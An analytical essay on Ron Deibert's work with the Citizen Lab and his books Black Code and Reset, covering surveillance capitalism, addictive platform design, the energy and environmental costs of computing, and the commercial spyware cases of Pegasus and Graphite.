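# Ron Deibert's "Reset" and the Citizen Lab's critique of surveillance capitalism

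## Ron Deibert, the Citizen Lab and the argument from "Black Code" to "Reset"

Ronald J. Deibert is a Canadian political scientist who studies how governments, companies and criminals use digital networks to gain power over people. In 2001 he founded the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and he still directs it. The Lab investigates spying, censorship and other digital threats to civil society, which includes citizens and their associations, journalists, universities and campaign groups, but not governments or companies. According to his Citizen Lab staff biography, *Ron Deibert*, the group has produced more than 180 reports under his leadership.

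Deibert has also written for a wider public. *Black Code* (2013) is about the hidden contest among states, criminals and security contractors for control of the internet. *Reset*, the book of his 2020 Massey Lectures for the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), is about surveillance capitalism, an economic model in which companies profit by collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. In both books Deibert warns that those who hold power over communications will abuse it unless something checks them. *Black Code* traces the problem to an open and badly secured network, while *Reset* traces it to the way the large platforms earn their money.

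### An inspector without a treaty

The idea for the Lab came from arms control. As a graduate student, Deibert did contract work for a small unit of Canada's foreign ministry that dealt with verification, which means checking whether states keep the weapons agreements they have signed. Verifiers combined satellite images, underwater sensors and seismic monitors to look for cheating on nuclear and chemical weapons. In the Munk School's *In Conversation with Ron Deibert* (2020), he recalls realizing that a similar mix of tools could uncover abuses of power by governments and companies in the world's telecommunications.

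His reading of Harold Innis, a Canadian scholar of communications, led him in the same direction. Innis held that the physical properties of a medium favour some institutions over others. In *Reset*, Deibert (2021) quotes him on the early medieval Church. When the spread of Islam cut off Europe's papyrus, scribes turned to parchment, which a scattered farming economy could supply. In recopying the old rolls, they favoured Christian writing and neglected pagan texts. Deibert took from Innis the habit of looking beneath the content of communications to the cables, routers and protocols. He was also struck by how much of the world's traffic the US National Security Agency and its allies intercepted, and he wondered why researchers could not build a public version of that capacity and point it at governments. He called the result "counter-intelligence for global civil society".

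The parallel with arms control is imperfect. An arms control verifier checks conduct against an agreement that states have accepted, but the Lab had no such agreement and no right to inspect anything. It has had to rely on victims who let researchers examine their devices, on the traces that attackers leave in networks, and on publicity afterwards. Deibert admits that in the early days the group had no basis for claiming to do counter-intelligence for anyone. It did, however, have a combination of skills rare in a university department. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026), a submission by Lab researchers to Canada's refugee board, describes the Lab as mixing methods from political science, law, computer science and area studies, and as working independently of government and corporate interests.

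### GhostNet

The investigation that made the Lab well known shows how the method works. Between June 2008 and March 2009 the Information Warfare Monitor, a joint project of the Citizen Lab and an Ottawa consultancy called the SecDev Group, investigated claims that someone was spying on the Tibetan exile movement. A field researcher with long-standing ties to the community got permission to interview staff and examine computers in the Dalai Lama's private office, the Tibetan government-in-exile and several other Tibetan organisations. The team installed Wireshark, a program that records all traffic in and out of a computer. In the Dalai Lama's office they chose one of 23 computers and found that it was exchanging messages with servers its owners knew nothing about.

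In the second phase, researchers in Toronto followed the recorded traffic to its destinations and found that the attackers had not secured the web pages they used to run four of their control servers. For two weeks the team watched through these pages as the operators sent commands to their victims' computers. The Information Warfare Monitor's *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) reported at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries.

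The attack was simple. One email, apparently from a Free Tibet campaign address, carried a Word document about an identity booklet for exiles. Opening it installed a hidden program, and only 11 of 34 antivirus products recognised the file as dangerous. The attackers then instructed infected machines to download a remote-control tool, gh0st RAT, which let them search files, log keystrokes and switch on the camera or microphone. They used stolen documents and contact lists to make the next round of emails convincing.

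The investigators classed 397 of the computers, about three in ten, as high-value targets, including machines in foreign ministries, embassies and news organisations. That figure needs some care because the team graded each identification by confidence, and at the lowest grade it had only the computer's name to go on, which an owner can set to anything. The team was even more cautious about who was responsible. Several of the attackers' connections led back to Hainan Island, where China has a signals intelligence facility, and many of the targets mattered to Chinese foreign policy. But the Information Warfare Monitor left open the possibility of criminals working for profit, coincidence, or another state operating through Chinese machines. China denied involvement, and according to a Harvard reference page nobody found a conclusive link. Later retellings have been less careful. Myers (2013),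 for example, writes in a review of *Black Code* that Deibert and his colleagues traced the network to a Chinese army compound.

The Monitor analysed its data with software from Palantir, a data-analysis company that it also listed as a donor. The Lab has therefore sometimes accepted help from companies while remaining independent of corporate interests.

Deibert still ranks investigating targeted espionage against dissidents as the Lab's greatest achievement. Since GhostNet, much of this work has concerned commercial spyware, which private firms sell, mostly to governments, and which secretly takes over a target's phone or computer. The best-known case involves Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident who was in contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before Khashoggi's murder. More recently, the Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026), researched with the SHARE Foundation, found with high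 confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement, had been hacked with the NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. The original case for the Lab, that nobody else was looking, still applies. Potter (2026), in *The threat intelligence industry has a blind spot*, reports Deibert's complaint that commercial threat reports overlook attacks on civil society and so give their buyers an incomplete picture.

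### The diagnosis of "Black Code"

Deibert first set out the argument years before GhostNet, in the academic article *Black Code* (Deibert, 2003), whose title he reused for the book. He argued that the internet's openness was a property of the technology at that moment, and that people could engineer it away. Many scholars at the time assumed that the internet was open by nature and would wear down authoritarian governments. But states were learning to filter content, legislatures had widened police and intelligence powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an arms race in cyberspace had become a real prospect.

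In the 2003 article, Deibert already warns that companies are reshaping the internet, but he means chiefly copyright owners, especially record labels and film studios. He describes a maker of garage-door openers that used an American copyright law to stop rivals selling universal remote controls, and a bill in Congress that would have given copyright holders near-immunity for hacking computers they suspected were being used to trade pirated files.

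The book came out ten years later, a month before the public learned of PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance programme. Deibert gives its title three meanings. "Black code" refers to the mass of software and rules that ordinary users never see. It also refers to the criminal forces moving into cyberspace, such as the Koobface gang, which preyed on social media users, and to the growing role of national security agencies and their contractors. Myers gives the example of FinSpy, a commercial product that lets its operator listen to Skype calls, turn on webcams and search hard disks. The Lab found it in use in at least 25 countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

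All three rest on a claim about openness. Anyone can connect to the internet and build on it, which is why it grew so fast and why a small campaign group can reach the world. The same openness lets criminals and spies reach that group. In GhostNet, for example, the infected attachments worked because Tibetan organisations depended on exchanging documents with supporters abroad. Refusing to open anything from outside would have made them safer but unable to do their work. Deibert worries that insecurity gives governments a reason to clamp down, that they do much of this in secret, and that their controls damage the openness that made the network worth protecting.

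The book does discuss the companies that hold people's data. Open Library's entry for *Black code* (2013) lists a chapter titled "Big data: They reap what we sow", and Myers reads the book as suggesting that corporate incursions, through licence agreements and consumer monitoring, may be a more imminent danger than crime or cyberwar. But big data is one topic among many, and much of the book treats companies as holders of information that governments press them to hand over or censor.

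### What changed in "Reset"

By 2020 Deibert had moved the business model to the centre of his argument. He takes the term surveillance capitalism from Shoshana Zuboff, a professor of business management, though he credits the Canadian sociologist Vincent Mosco with coining it in 2014. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff makes a comparison with Karl Marx's history of capitalism, writing that industrialists laid claim to land and labour, whereas surveillance capitalist companies lay claim to private experience and turn it into goods for sale.

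In Deibert's account, a company offers a free service, such as a social network, a search engine or a game, and records what its users do, where they are, whom they know and what device they use. Its software combines those records with data from other sources to infer what each person is like and what they will probably do next. Advertisers pay to reach people selected on the basis of these inferences. Because more data may always improve the inferences, the company always has a reason to collect more, and so to attach new sensors to phones, homes, cars and bodies. "There can be no logical endpoint," Deibert told the Munk School. A data-driven platform is an online service whose income depends on user data in this way.

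In a 2019 article, Deibert took an example from Facebook's patent applications. One describes a way of using credit-card transactions and location to predict when a person is about to go through a life event, such as a graduation or the birth of a child, and telling advertisers, who are the customers for the prediction. The application shows that Facebook thought the idea worth protecting, but it does not prove that the company ever used the method.

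Diamond and Deibert disagree somewhat about where the money comes from. In *Rebooting Democracy*, a sympathetic review of *Reset*, Diamond (2021), a Stanford scholar of democracy, says that revenue comes mainly from amassing and commercialising personal data rather than from selling advertisements. Deibert (2019) describes advertising as the main way in which data become income, with the sale of access to other firms as a further source. His account makes the incentive easier to see, because a platform that depends on targeted advertising needs both people's data and their continued attention.

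The habit extends beyond social media. Deibert mentions the most popular brand of consumer drone, whose apps send details of trips and locations to the manufacturer's servers in China and to advertising firms. This matters to the Lab's older concerns because a government that wants to watch its citizens no longer has to build the whole surveillance system itself. It can demand the data, buy them, or break into the poorly secured devices and accounts that hold them. Here the argument of *Reset* goes beyond what the Lab's forensic work can support. Evidence that Pegasus infected a particular phone does not show that the advertising business made the infection possible, and phones would have exploitable flaws even without that business. Deibert argues that the two are connected because firms racing to add features and gather data have treated security as an afterthought.

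Deibert also writes that societies are complex and that single-cause explanations of their troubles are almost always wrong. He prefers to think of social media as an environment, in the biological sense, that helps some practices to multiply and others to wither. People spread lies long before Facebook, but the platforms' algorithms made conditions better for liars. This is easier to defend than the claim that social media caused polarisation or the decline of trust, but it is harder to test, because almost any trend is compatible with an environment that favours it.

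### Four painful truths

The 2019 article presented the diagnosis as three "painful truths". Deibert called them that because many experts accept them but few people want to face what they imply. He added a fourth in *Reset*.

1. Social media companies live by the surveillance of personal data, which they use to aim advertising at their users.
2. People agree to this, but not entirely wittingly. Hardly anyone reads the terms of service, and designers borrow from behavioural psychology to make the products hard to put down.
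3. Social media encourage authoritarian practices, meaning acts that control people, sow confusion or undermine public accountability, whether a dictatorship or a democracy commits them. The data that companies gather for profit also serve states that want control.
4. The communications system does serious environmental damage through mining, manufacturing, energy use and waste.

Each has a chapter in *Reset*: "The Market for Our Minds", "Toxic Addiction Machines", "A Great Leap Forward . . . for the Abuse of Power" and "Burning Data". A fifth chapter, "Retreat, Reform, Restraint", discusses remedies. The book first appeared in Canada in September 2020. That November, CBC Radio broadcast the lectures in six parts on its programme *Ideas*, according to the Citizen Lab's *Ron Deibert Delivers Massey Lectures and Publishes RESET* (2020). The book won the Shaughnessy Cohen Prize for Political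 Writing in 2021.

Deibert wrote *Reset* in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, with his non-academic friends in mind as readers. He told the Munk School that the Lab's reports have to be meticulous and "very clinical" because so much is at stake in them, and that writing the lectures felt like being "unplugged". He says he is combining other people's research more than putting forward a single original argument, and that he did not source the book as he would a peer-reviewed one, though he published a detailed bibliography separately. The book's claims about addiction or electricity are therefore only as reliable as the studies he drew on, and do not automatically share the authority of the GhostNet report, which was based on direct observation of the servers.

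## Addictive design and the ecological cost of computing

Two of Deibert's painful truths are claims that other researchers can measure: that designers make platforms hard to put down, and that computing does serious damage to the natural world. Deibert writes that controlled experiments can show how a digital experience changes one person's thinking or behaviour, but that social media's influence on polarisation or authoritarianism is "far more difficult to untangle" from other causes.

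### Consent and compulsion

Few people read the terms of service before accepting them. Deibert gives the example of a software firm that put an offer of $1,000 at the end of its terms. It took four months and 3,000 downloads for one person to claim it. In *Reset*, as Diamond notes, he argues that such agreements "trivialize" consent. Refusing also has a downside, since teenagers who leave a platform may lose touch with their friends. However, the $1,000 offer shows only that people skip the terms, and they might have accepted them even if they had read them.

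Deibert argues that design keeps people on a platform once they have joined. The method goes back to the psychologist B.F. Skinner, who changed behaviour through rewards and punishments. Rewards that come at unpredictable intervals are especially good at keeping a behaviour going, because any attempt might bring one. People who open an app sometimes find a message or a batch of "likes" and sometimes find nothing, so they check again. Red dots, banners and vibrations bring back people who drift away. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, has said that the company designed such features to give users "a little dopamine hit".

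Firms plainly use these techniques, but some of Deibert's evidence for their strength is poor. In 2019 he wrote that levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, rise by as much as 13 percent when people use social media for ten minutes. He cited the blog of Buffer, a company that sells tools for scheduling posts. The number comes from a 2010 article in the magazine *Fast Company* by the journalist Adam Penenberg, who gave blood before and after ten minutes on Twitter. His oxytocin rose by 13.2 percent, but he was the only subject and there was no control. Deibert also cites a study in ten countries in which most students failed to last a day without social media and described themselves as anxious or addicted. But the students had to give up all media, including music and television, so their distress is weak evidence about social media in particular.

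*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) provides firmer evidence from an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The economists paid some participants to cut their use for three weeks and gave others a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Those with the tool cut their use by about 16 percent, though people who wanted every minute they spent would have had no reason to use it. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. That is a large share, but it also implies that people would choose most of their use even on reflection, which fits badly with the phrase "addiction machines".

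In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury awarded her $6 million, and both companies disputed the verdict. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that mainly concerned what the company had told the public about children's safety. The Los Angeles verdict supports Deibert's view that design can harm people and that companies are responsible for it, but one person's case cannot show how common such harm is.

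### Can a platform change minds?

Deibert and many others cite a Facebook experiment as evidence that a product can change what its users believe, which is a stronger claim than that it is hard to put down. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock 2014) describes how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012 without telling them. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, while control groups lost posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

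People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand (0.1 percentage points), and those who saw fewer negative posts cut their negative words by 0.07 points. The largest effect was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, tiny compared with the ordinary differences between users. Deibert writes that the experiment "modified the emotions" of more than 689,000 users, but that figure includes the control groups, and the words people post don't reliably show what they feel. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that the effect was trivial, arguing that across a network as large as Facebook it would still alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

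The experiment supports Deibert on the lack of consent, regardless of its effect size, because the company experimented on people who did not know they were taking part. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, by a group of journal editors, describes how the public outcry drew attention to the ethics of such research.

Deibert cites a 2017 study by Matz and colleagues, who matched advertisements to personality traits inferred from Facebook "likes". In their best-known trial, people shown matched advertisements for beauty products made about 50 percent more purchases than people shown mismatched ones. But of the roughly 3.1 million people the campaign reached, 390 bought something. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's software had helped decide who saw each advertisement, so the comparison was not properly random.

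Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks critics of the industry have believed its marketing. He directs this criticism at Zuboff. He has praised Deibert's work, calling *Black Code* "absolutely brilliant and important", and Deibert (2020), in *CBC Massey Lectures (RESET)*, reproduces his praise for *Reset*. In a summary of his book for Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow rejects the idea that big technology companies have built a "mind-control ray" from personal data, and argues that their power comes from monopoly. Someone may believe a false answer at the top of Google's results because Google is usually right and they have no second search engine to check it against. In Pluralistic's *The Persuaders (how minds really change)*, he adds that critics distrust everything these companies say except their boasts to advertisers. He dismisses talk of "dopamine loops" as a distraction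 that leads people to demand that platforms police their users, which only the largest companies can afford to do.

Zuboff's answer to the monopoly argument is that breaking up the giants would leave ten surveillance capitalists where there had been two, according to *Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021), a Spanish summary of an essay by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, blames both surveillance and monopoly, which seems right. Doctorow accepts that the files companies keep on people can be used against political opponents, the part of the argument that matters most to the Citizen Lab. His objection is a stronger challenge to "Toxic Addiction Machines" than to anything Deibert writes about spying.

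In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Evgeny Morozov doubts that Google's profits come mainly from its users' data. He compares Google with the music service Spotify, which also offers something free and sells advertisements alongside it. In 2020 Spotify lost $810 million, while Google's parent company earned $41 billion. Spotify pays record labels for its songs, but Google pays nothing to most of the publishers whose pages fill its search results. Morozov thinks this free material explains far more of Google's profit than personal data does.

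In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. Meta told investors to expect the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Its revenue the year before was $118 billion, so this kind of tracking was worth perhaps a twelfth of its sales. The estimate leaves out the data Meta collects on its own platforms, but it suggests that the business could survive much tighter limits than either its defenders or Zuboff might expect.

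Two recent experiments on the platform X bear more directly on politics. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports one conducted without the company's help. Its 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days before the 2024 US election, the extension moved those posts up in some volunteers' feeds and down in others'. Volunteers who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare a two-point shift to roughly three years of change in the American population.

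Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested the whole ranking system in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on issues such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither change significantly affected party allegiance or hostility to the other side.

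The algorithm held people's attention and changed some of their opinions without making them measurably more polarised. The two studies do not contradict each other, since Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one especially hostile kind of post, while Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed. Doctorow is right that nothing here resembles mind control, but a company that can shift opinion on a war by reordering posts has a power that deserves attention. These experiments also lasted only weeks, whereas people use platforms for years.

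### The figures in "Burning Data"

In the fourth chapter of *Reset*, Deibert rejects the idea that the "cloud" is weightless. Phones and computers need scores of metals and almost all the rare-earth elements. Most of these are costly and dirty to extract, and making electronics creates toxic by-products. Companies sell short-lived devices and encourage people to replace them. Data centres, the warehouses of computers behind online services, need electricity and often water for cooling.

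The case about devices is sound. According to Apple's environmental reports, making an iPhone produces around four-fifths of its lifetime emissions, so keeping a phone for longer cuts emissions more than using it less. Communications devices also create considerable waste, though less than the usual headline figure suggests. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024) counted 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, but that includes washing machines and refrigerators. Small computing and telecommunications equipment, including phones, made up 4.6 million tonnes, and recyclers are known to have collected only about a fifth of it.

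Deibert's numbers for energy and emissions are weaker. A reviewer for rabble.ca (2020) found the chapter extremely compelling and singled out its claim that sending 65 emails is roughly equivalent to driving a kilometre. At four grams of carbon dioxide per email, a common estimate, 65 emails produce 260 grams, about what an average American car emits over a kilometre. But estimates for a single email vary widely. Holmen, a paper company with an interest in the comparison, gives figures from the carbon researcher Mike Berners-Lee of 0.4 grams for a short email and about 17 grams for one that takes ten minutes to write. On those figures, 65 emails produce between 26 grams and 1.1 kilograms. Most of the difference comes from how long someone's laptop is on.

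The comparison also misleads because most of the equipment that handles email stays on whether or not anyone is using it, while a car burns fuel only when someone drives it. Researchers calculate a figure per email by dividing the electricity that devices, networks and data centres use by the traffic. If a router draws 100 watts when idle and 110 when busy, dividing its electricity among the day's messages gives each one a share, but deleting a message would save almost nothing because the router would still draw at least 100 watts. Mytton, who studies the energy use of data centres, pointed out in a 2024 paper that network energy use is not directly proportional to the volume of data.

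In 2019 Deibert suggested that if it is wise to conserve energy, it might be wise to conserve data as well. An individual who clears out an inbox saves almost no energy. Sustained growth in traffic matters more because it eventually leads companies to build more capacity, but the companies then make the decisions that count.

Diamond reports Deibert's claim that global communications use 7 percent of the world's electricity, a share that could triple in ten years. The MIT Climate Portal's *Climate and The Internet* (2017) had already given the same figure for information and computing technology as a whole. It now looks high. Malmodin and colleagues (2024), in *ICT sector electricity consumption and greenhouse gas emissions*, estimated that the sector used about 4 percent of the world's electricity in 2020, counting networks, data centres and users' devices.

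The predicted tripling has not begun. The forecast resembles one by a researcher at the Chinese company Huawei, who warned in 2017 that connected devices could use up to 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2025. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, listed that warning among the misleading numbers in press coverage, and was right about this one. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the agency put their use at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expected it to reach some 950, around 3 percent of the total, by 2030. Data centres are only part of what Deibert means by communications, but the networks and devices that make up the rest would have to use about 18 percent to bring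 the total to 21 percent, and no current trend would take them there.

The publisher's outline of Deibert's chapter wrongly puts the emissions of cloud computing above those of the airline industry. By the agency's figures, electricity for all the world's data centres causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and aviation emits roughly five times as much.

### From efficiency to AI

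Forecasts like Huawei's failed because they assumed energy use would rise with the volume of data. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that computing work in data centres grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6 percent. Chips did more work per watt, operators ran many tasks on one machine, and companies closed inefficient server rooms and moved their work to very large centres that used less energy for cooling. When *Reset* appeared, data centres still used only about 1 percent of the world's electricity, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in the World Economic Forum's *This is the carbon footprint of your internet activity* (2020). Deibert's fears about electricity were largely mistaken for the decade in which social media and targeted advertising grew fastest.

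Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips that draw far more power than ordinary servers, and demand for them has now outrun the gains in efficiency. Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the use of those built for AI grew faster still. The change is sharpest in the United States. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that data centre consumption there rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity.

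Global shares also don't show how data centres affect the people who live near them. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed more than ten times as much. Farming uses far more, but data centres' water use is concentrated in certain places. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, a figure that became public only after a legal dispute with a newspaper.

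These local effects have become a political issue. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, most of them proposals to restrict construction. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), on the news site Political Wire, reports that they sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes show that people who live near data centres now notice the physical side of computing, which Deibert complained was hidden from view, although the results do not show that his global figures were right.

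Whether surveillance capitalism is to blame depends on what the computing is for. The International Energy Agency expects servers that mainly run AI to account for nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity use up to 2030, and conventional servers for about a fifth, with cooling and other equipment making up the rest. AI is therefore the main cause of the growth, and much of it earns money from subscriptions and business customers, which doesn't require profiling anyone for advertisers. But AI and surveillance capitalism are hard to separate completely. Meta pays for its data centres almost entirely from advertising revenue, and both Meta and Google use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Neither company publishes how much electricity this uses.

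The link is even weaker for mining and discarded phones. Apple makes most of its money by selling devices, and would still have reason to sell people new ones if targeted advertising disappeared. The damage Deibert identifies is real, but a law ending the trade in personal data would not stop most of it.

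## Restraint as a governing principle, and its critics

Deibert's remedy is restraint, the principle that law, oversight and self-discipline should limit power over communications. He told the Munk School that in everyday use the word means keeping someone or something under control, including emotions and habits. He said the political idea goes back to ancient Greece and belongs to liberal-republicanism, the tradition that protects liberty by dividing power and checking those who hold it.

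### Mixture, division and restraint

Deibert developed the idea of restraint as part of a plan for internet security before he applied it to social media. Deibert (2012), in *Distributed Cyber Security as Cyber Strategy*, criticised Canada's official strategy for lacking a political philosophy. Engineers tend to treat security as finding and patching faults, but a government that secures a network also has to decide whom it is protecting, and from what. He proposed distributed security, a model in which many independent bodies secure the internet and check one another. Its three principles are mixture, which means that governments, companies, engineers and civic groups all take part; division, which means that none of them controls the others; and restraint, which means that each works within limits.

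His example is the operation against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that criminals had used to steal an estimated $100 million. In April 2011 the FBI and the US Justice Department, working with a non-profit group called the Internet Systems Consortium, took over the servers that controlled the network and sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malware, for which they needed a court order. Deibert approved of the cooperation but noted that nobody had asked the computers' owners for permission.

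Deibert cites *Bounding Power* (2007), by the American political theorist Daniel Deudney, for the tradition behind this model. Deudney argues that people face two dangers, violence where nobody rules and oppression where one ruler has all the power. Republics try to avoid both by making the holders of power restrain one another. As weapons reach further, these restraints must too, so Deudney extends the theory from the city-state to the world. Deibert applies it to a network that everyone shares. The fit is imperfect, because states that can destroy each other have a strong reason to accept mutual limits, whereas a state that spies on an exiled student has little to fear from the student.

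Stewardship, the other half of the remedy, concerns conduct more than institutions. In an essay for the 2012 Cyber Dialogue, Deibert defines it as an ethic of responsible behaviour towards shared resources. He gives universities a special role because the internet developed in them, academic freedom protects their researchers, and they are spread around the world. He also condemns vigilantes who break into computers, whatever their cause. American policy has since moved in the opposite direction. *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (Larson, 2026) describes a White House memorandum that gives few details but aims to let private businesses spy on or sabotage certain foreign actors. The plan would add companies to the mixture without specifying who would check them.

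### From engineers to regulators

In *Black Code*, Deibert mainly trusted bottom-up security, in which engineers around the world share information as peers. His 2012 paper recommended "a sharply limited role" for the Canadian government. But he also supported regulation, and the same paper called for stronger privacy commissioners, closer scrutiny of intelligence agencies and a law requiring companies to disclose data breaches.

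In *Toward a Human-Centric Approach to Cybersecurity* (2018), Deibert gave regulators a more prominent role than he had before. He wanted companies to be liable for misusing data, and he wanted privacy commissioners with "real teeth" who could fine companies, including those based abroad. He argued that independent agencies should have at least as much money as security agencies receive for cybersecurity. He wrote that voluntary good conduct by companies was necessary but unlikely to be enough. The change follows from his new diagnosis. Engineers can cooperate to shut down a criminal network that everyone wants gone, but they can't make Facebook collect less of the data its business depends on.

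The last chapter of *Reset* considers three responses. Retreat, or leaving the platforms, is not realistic for most people. Reform by the companies themselves, such as more moderation of dangerous posts, is too piecemeal. The third is restraint, which Deibert offers in *Retreat, Reform, Restraint* as a single principle for sorting through many, sometimes contradictory proposals. Diamond gives the fullest account of what Deibert would do.

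| Proposal | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|
| Limit the data that companies may collect and keep, and require consent before they pass it on | Platforms and other companies |
| Allow companies to share data with governments only under strict, independently supervised conditions | Companies and governments |
| Give oversight agencies more authority and bigger budgets | Companies, police and intelligence agencies |
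| Permit state use of spyware only where it is necessary, limited and proportionate | Security agencies |
| Restrict exports of spyware to authoritarian states | Spyware firms and their foreign customers |
| Let users see their data and move it to another platform | Platforms that make leaving costly |
| Let people choose who repairs their devices | Manufacturers |
| Promote end-to-end encryption, which only sender and recipient can undo, and tools for getting round censorship | Governments that spy on or censor people |
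| Renew civic education for the digital age | Users themselves |

The right to repair relates most directly to the ecological harm. Self-restraint is the vaguest item. Deibert means restraining both our "endless appetite for data" and our anger in online arguments.

Deibert would keep Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. He fears that without it, platforms would suppress lawful speech and competition would suffer. This fits the rest of his programme, which mostly concerns what companies do with data and seldom what people say. Keeping the law still leaves room for lawsuits over platform design, like the one in Los Angeles.

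### The phone of Omar Abdulaziz

In 2018 Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Quebec with a large following on YouTube and Twitter, received a text message about a parcel. Its link installed NSO's Pegasus spyware on his phone. The Citizen Lab attributed the attack to an operator connected to the Saudi government. As Diamond recounts, the spyware exposed his conversations with Jamal Khashoggi, including their contempt for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's regime and their plans for an online campaign against it. The Lab published its findings on 1 October 2018. The next day Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in their country's consulate in Istanbul. NSO denies that its technology had any part in the killing, and the infection doesn't prove that the intercepted messages led to it.

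Few of the restraints Deibert wants were in place. No independent court or parliament in Saudi Arabia could have stopped the operation. Israel required NSO to obtain export licences, but Saudi Arabia had still acquired Pegasus. The United States had put no trade restrictions on the company. Encryption was no defence either, because spyware on a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

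The operation also didn't depend on advertising, since NSO sells to governments. Diamond reports that the industry has more than 500 companies, and that law enforcement, intelligence and military agencies drive its growth. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to such tools. A ban on targeted advertising would leave nearly all of this trade intact, so the restraints have to apply to the sellers and the states that buy from them.

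In 2021 the US Commerce Department put the spyware company NSO on its Entity List, which makes it hard for American companies to do business with the firm. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order limiting federal use of commercial spyware, and in 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on people connected to Intellexa, the maker of a rival product called Predator. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in 2019 for hacking its users. NSO claimed the immunity of the foreign governments it served, but a US appeals court rejected that claim in 2021. The judge called it an "easy case", according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021).

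### How the restraints have held

The executive branch has since relaxed some of its own measures. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three senior figures linked to Intellexa. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them over Predator abuses. NSO is still on the Entity List, but it has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020 and is now chaired by a former Trump ambassador.

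The clearest test of the executive order is a $2 million contract that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed with Paragon Solutions in September 2024, eighteen months after the order was issued. Paragon makes Graphite, which can break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The government stopped work on the contract only in October, a week after news of it broke, as the digital rights group Access Now points out. That timing supports Deibert's faith in publicity more than it shows that the order worked. Researchers later confirmed that Graphite had infected the phones of journalists and activists in Italy. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025, and a procurement notice closed it out on 20 January 2026.

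In April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that he had approved a spyware tool for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) took the tool to be Graphite, but Lyons did not name it, and Michigan Public later treated ICE's use of Graphite as an open question. Lee, Brown and Ansari (2025), three Democratic members of the House, had quoted the order when asking about the contract. The order forbids operational use of commercial spyware only where it poses significant security risks to the US government or significant risks of misuse by foreigners. Lyons certified that his agency's tool posed neither. Deibert wants spyware use to be transparent and answerable to an independent body, but under the order the head of the agency vouched for his own purchase.

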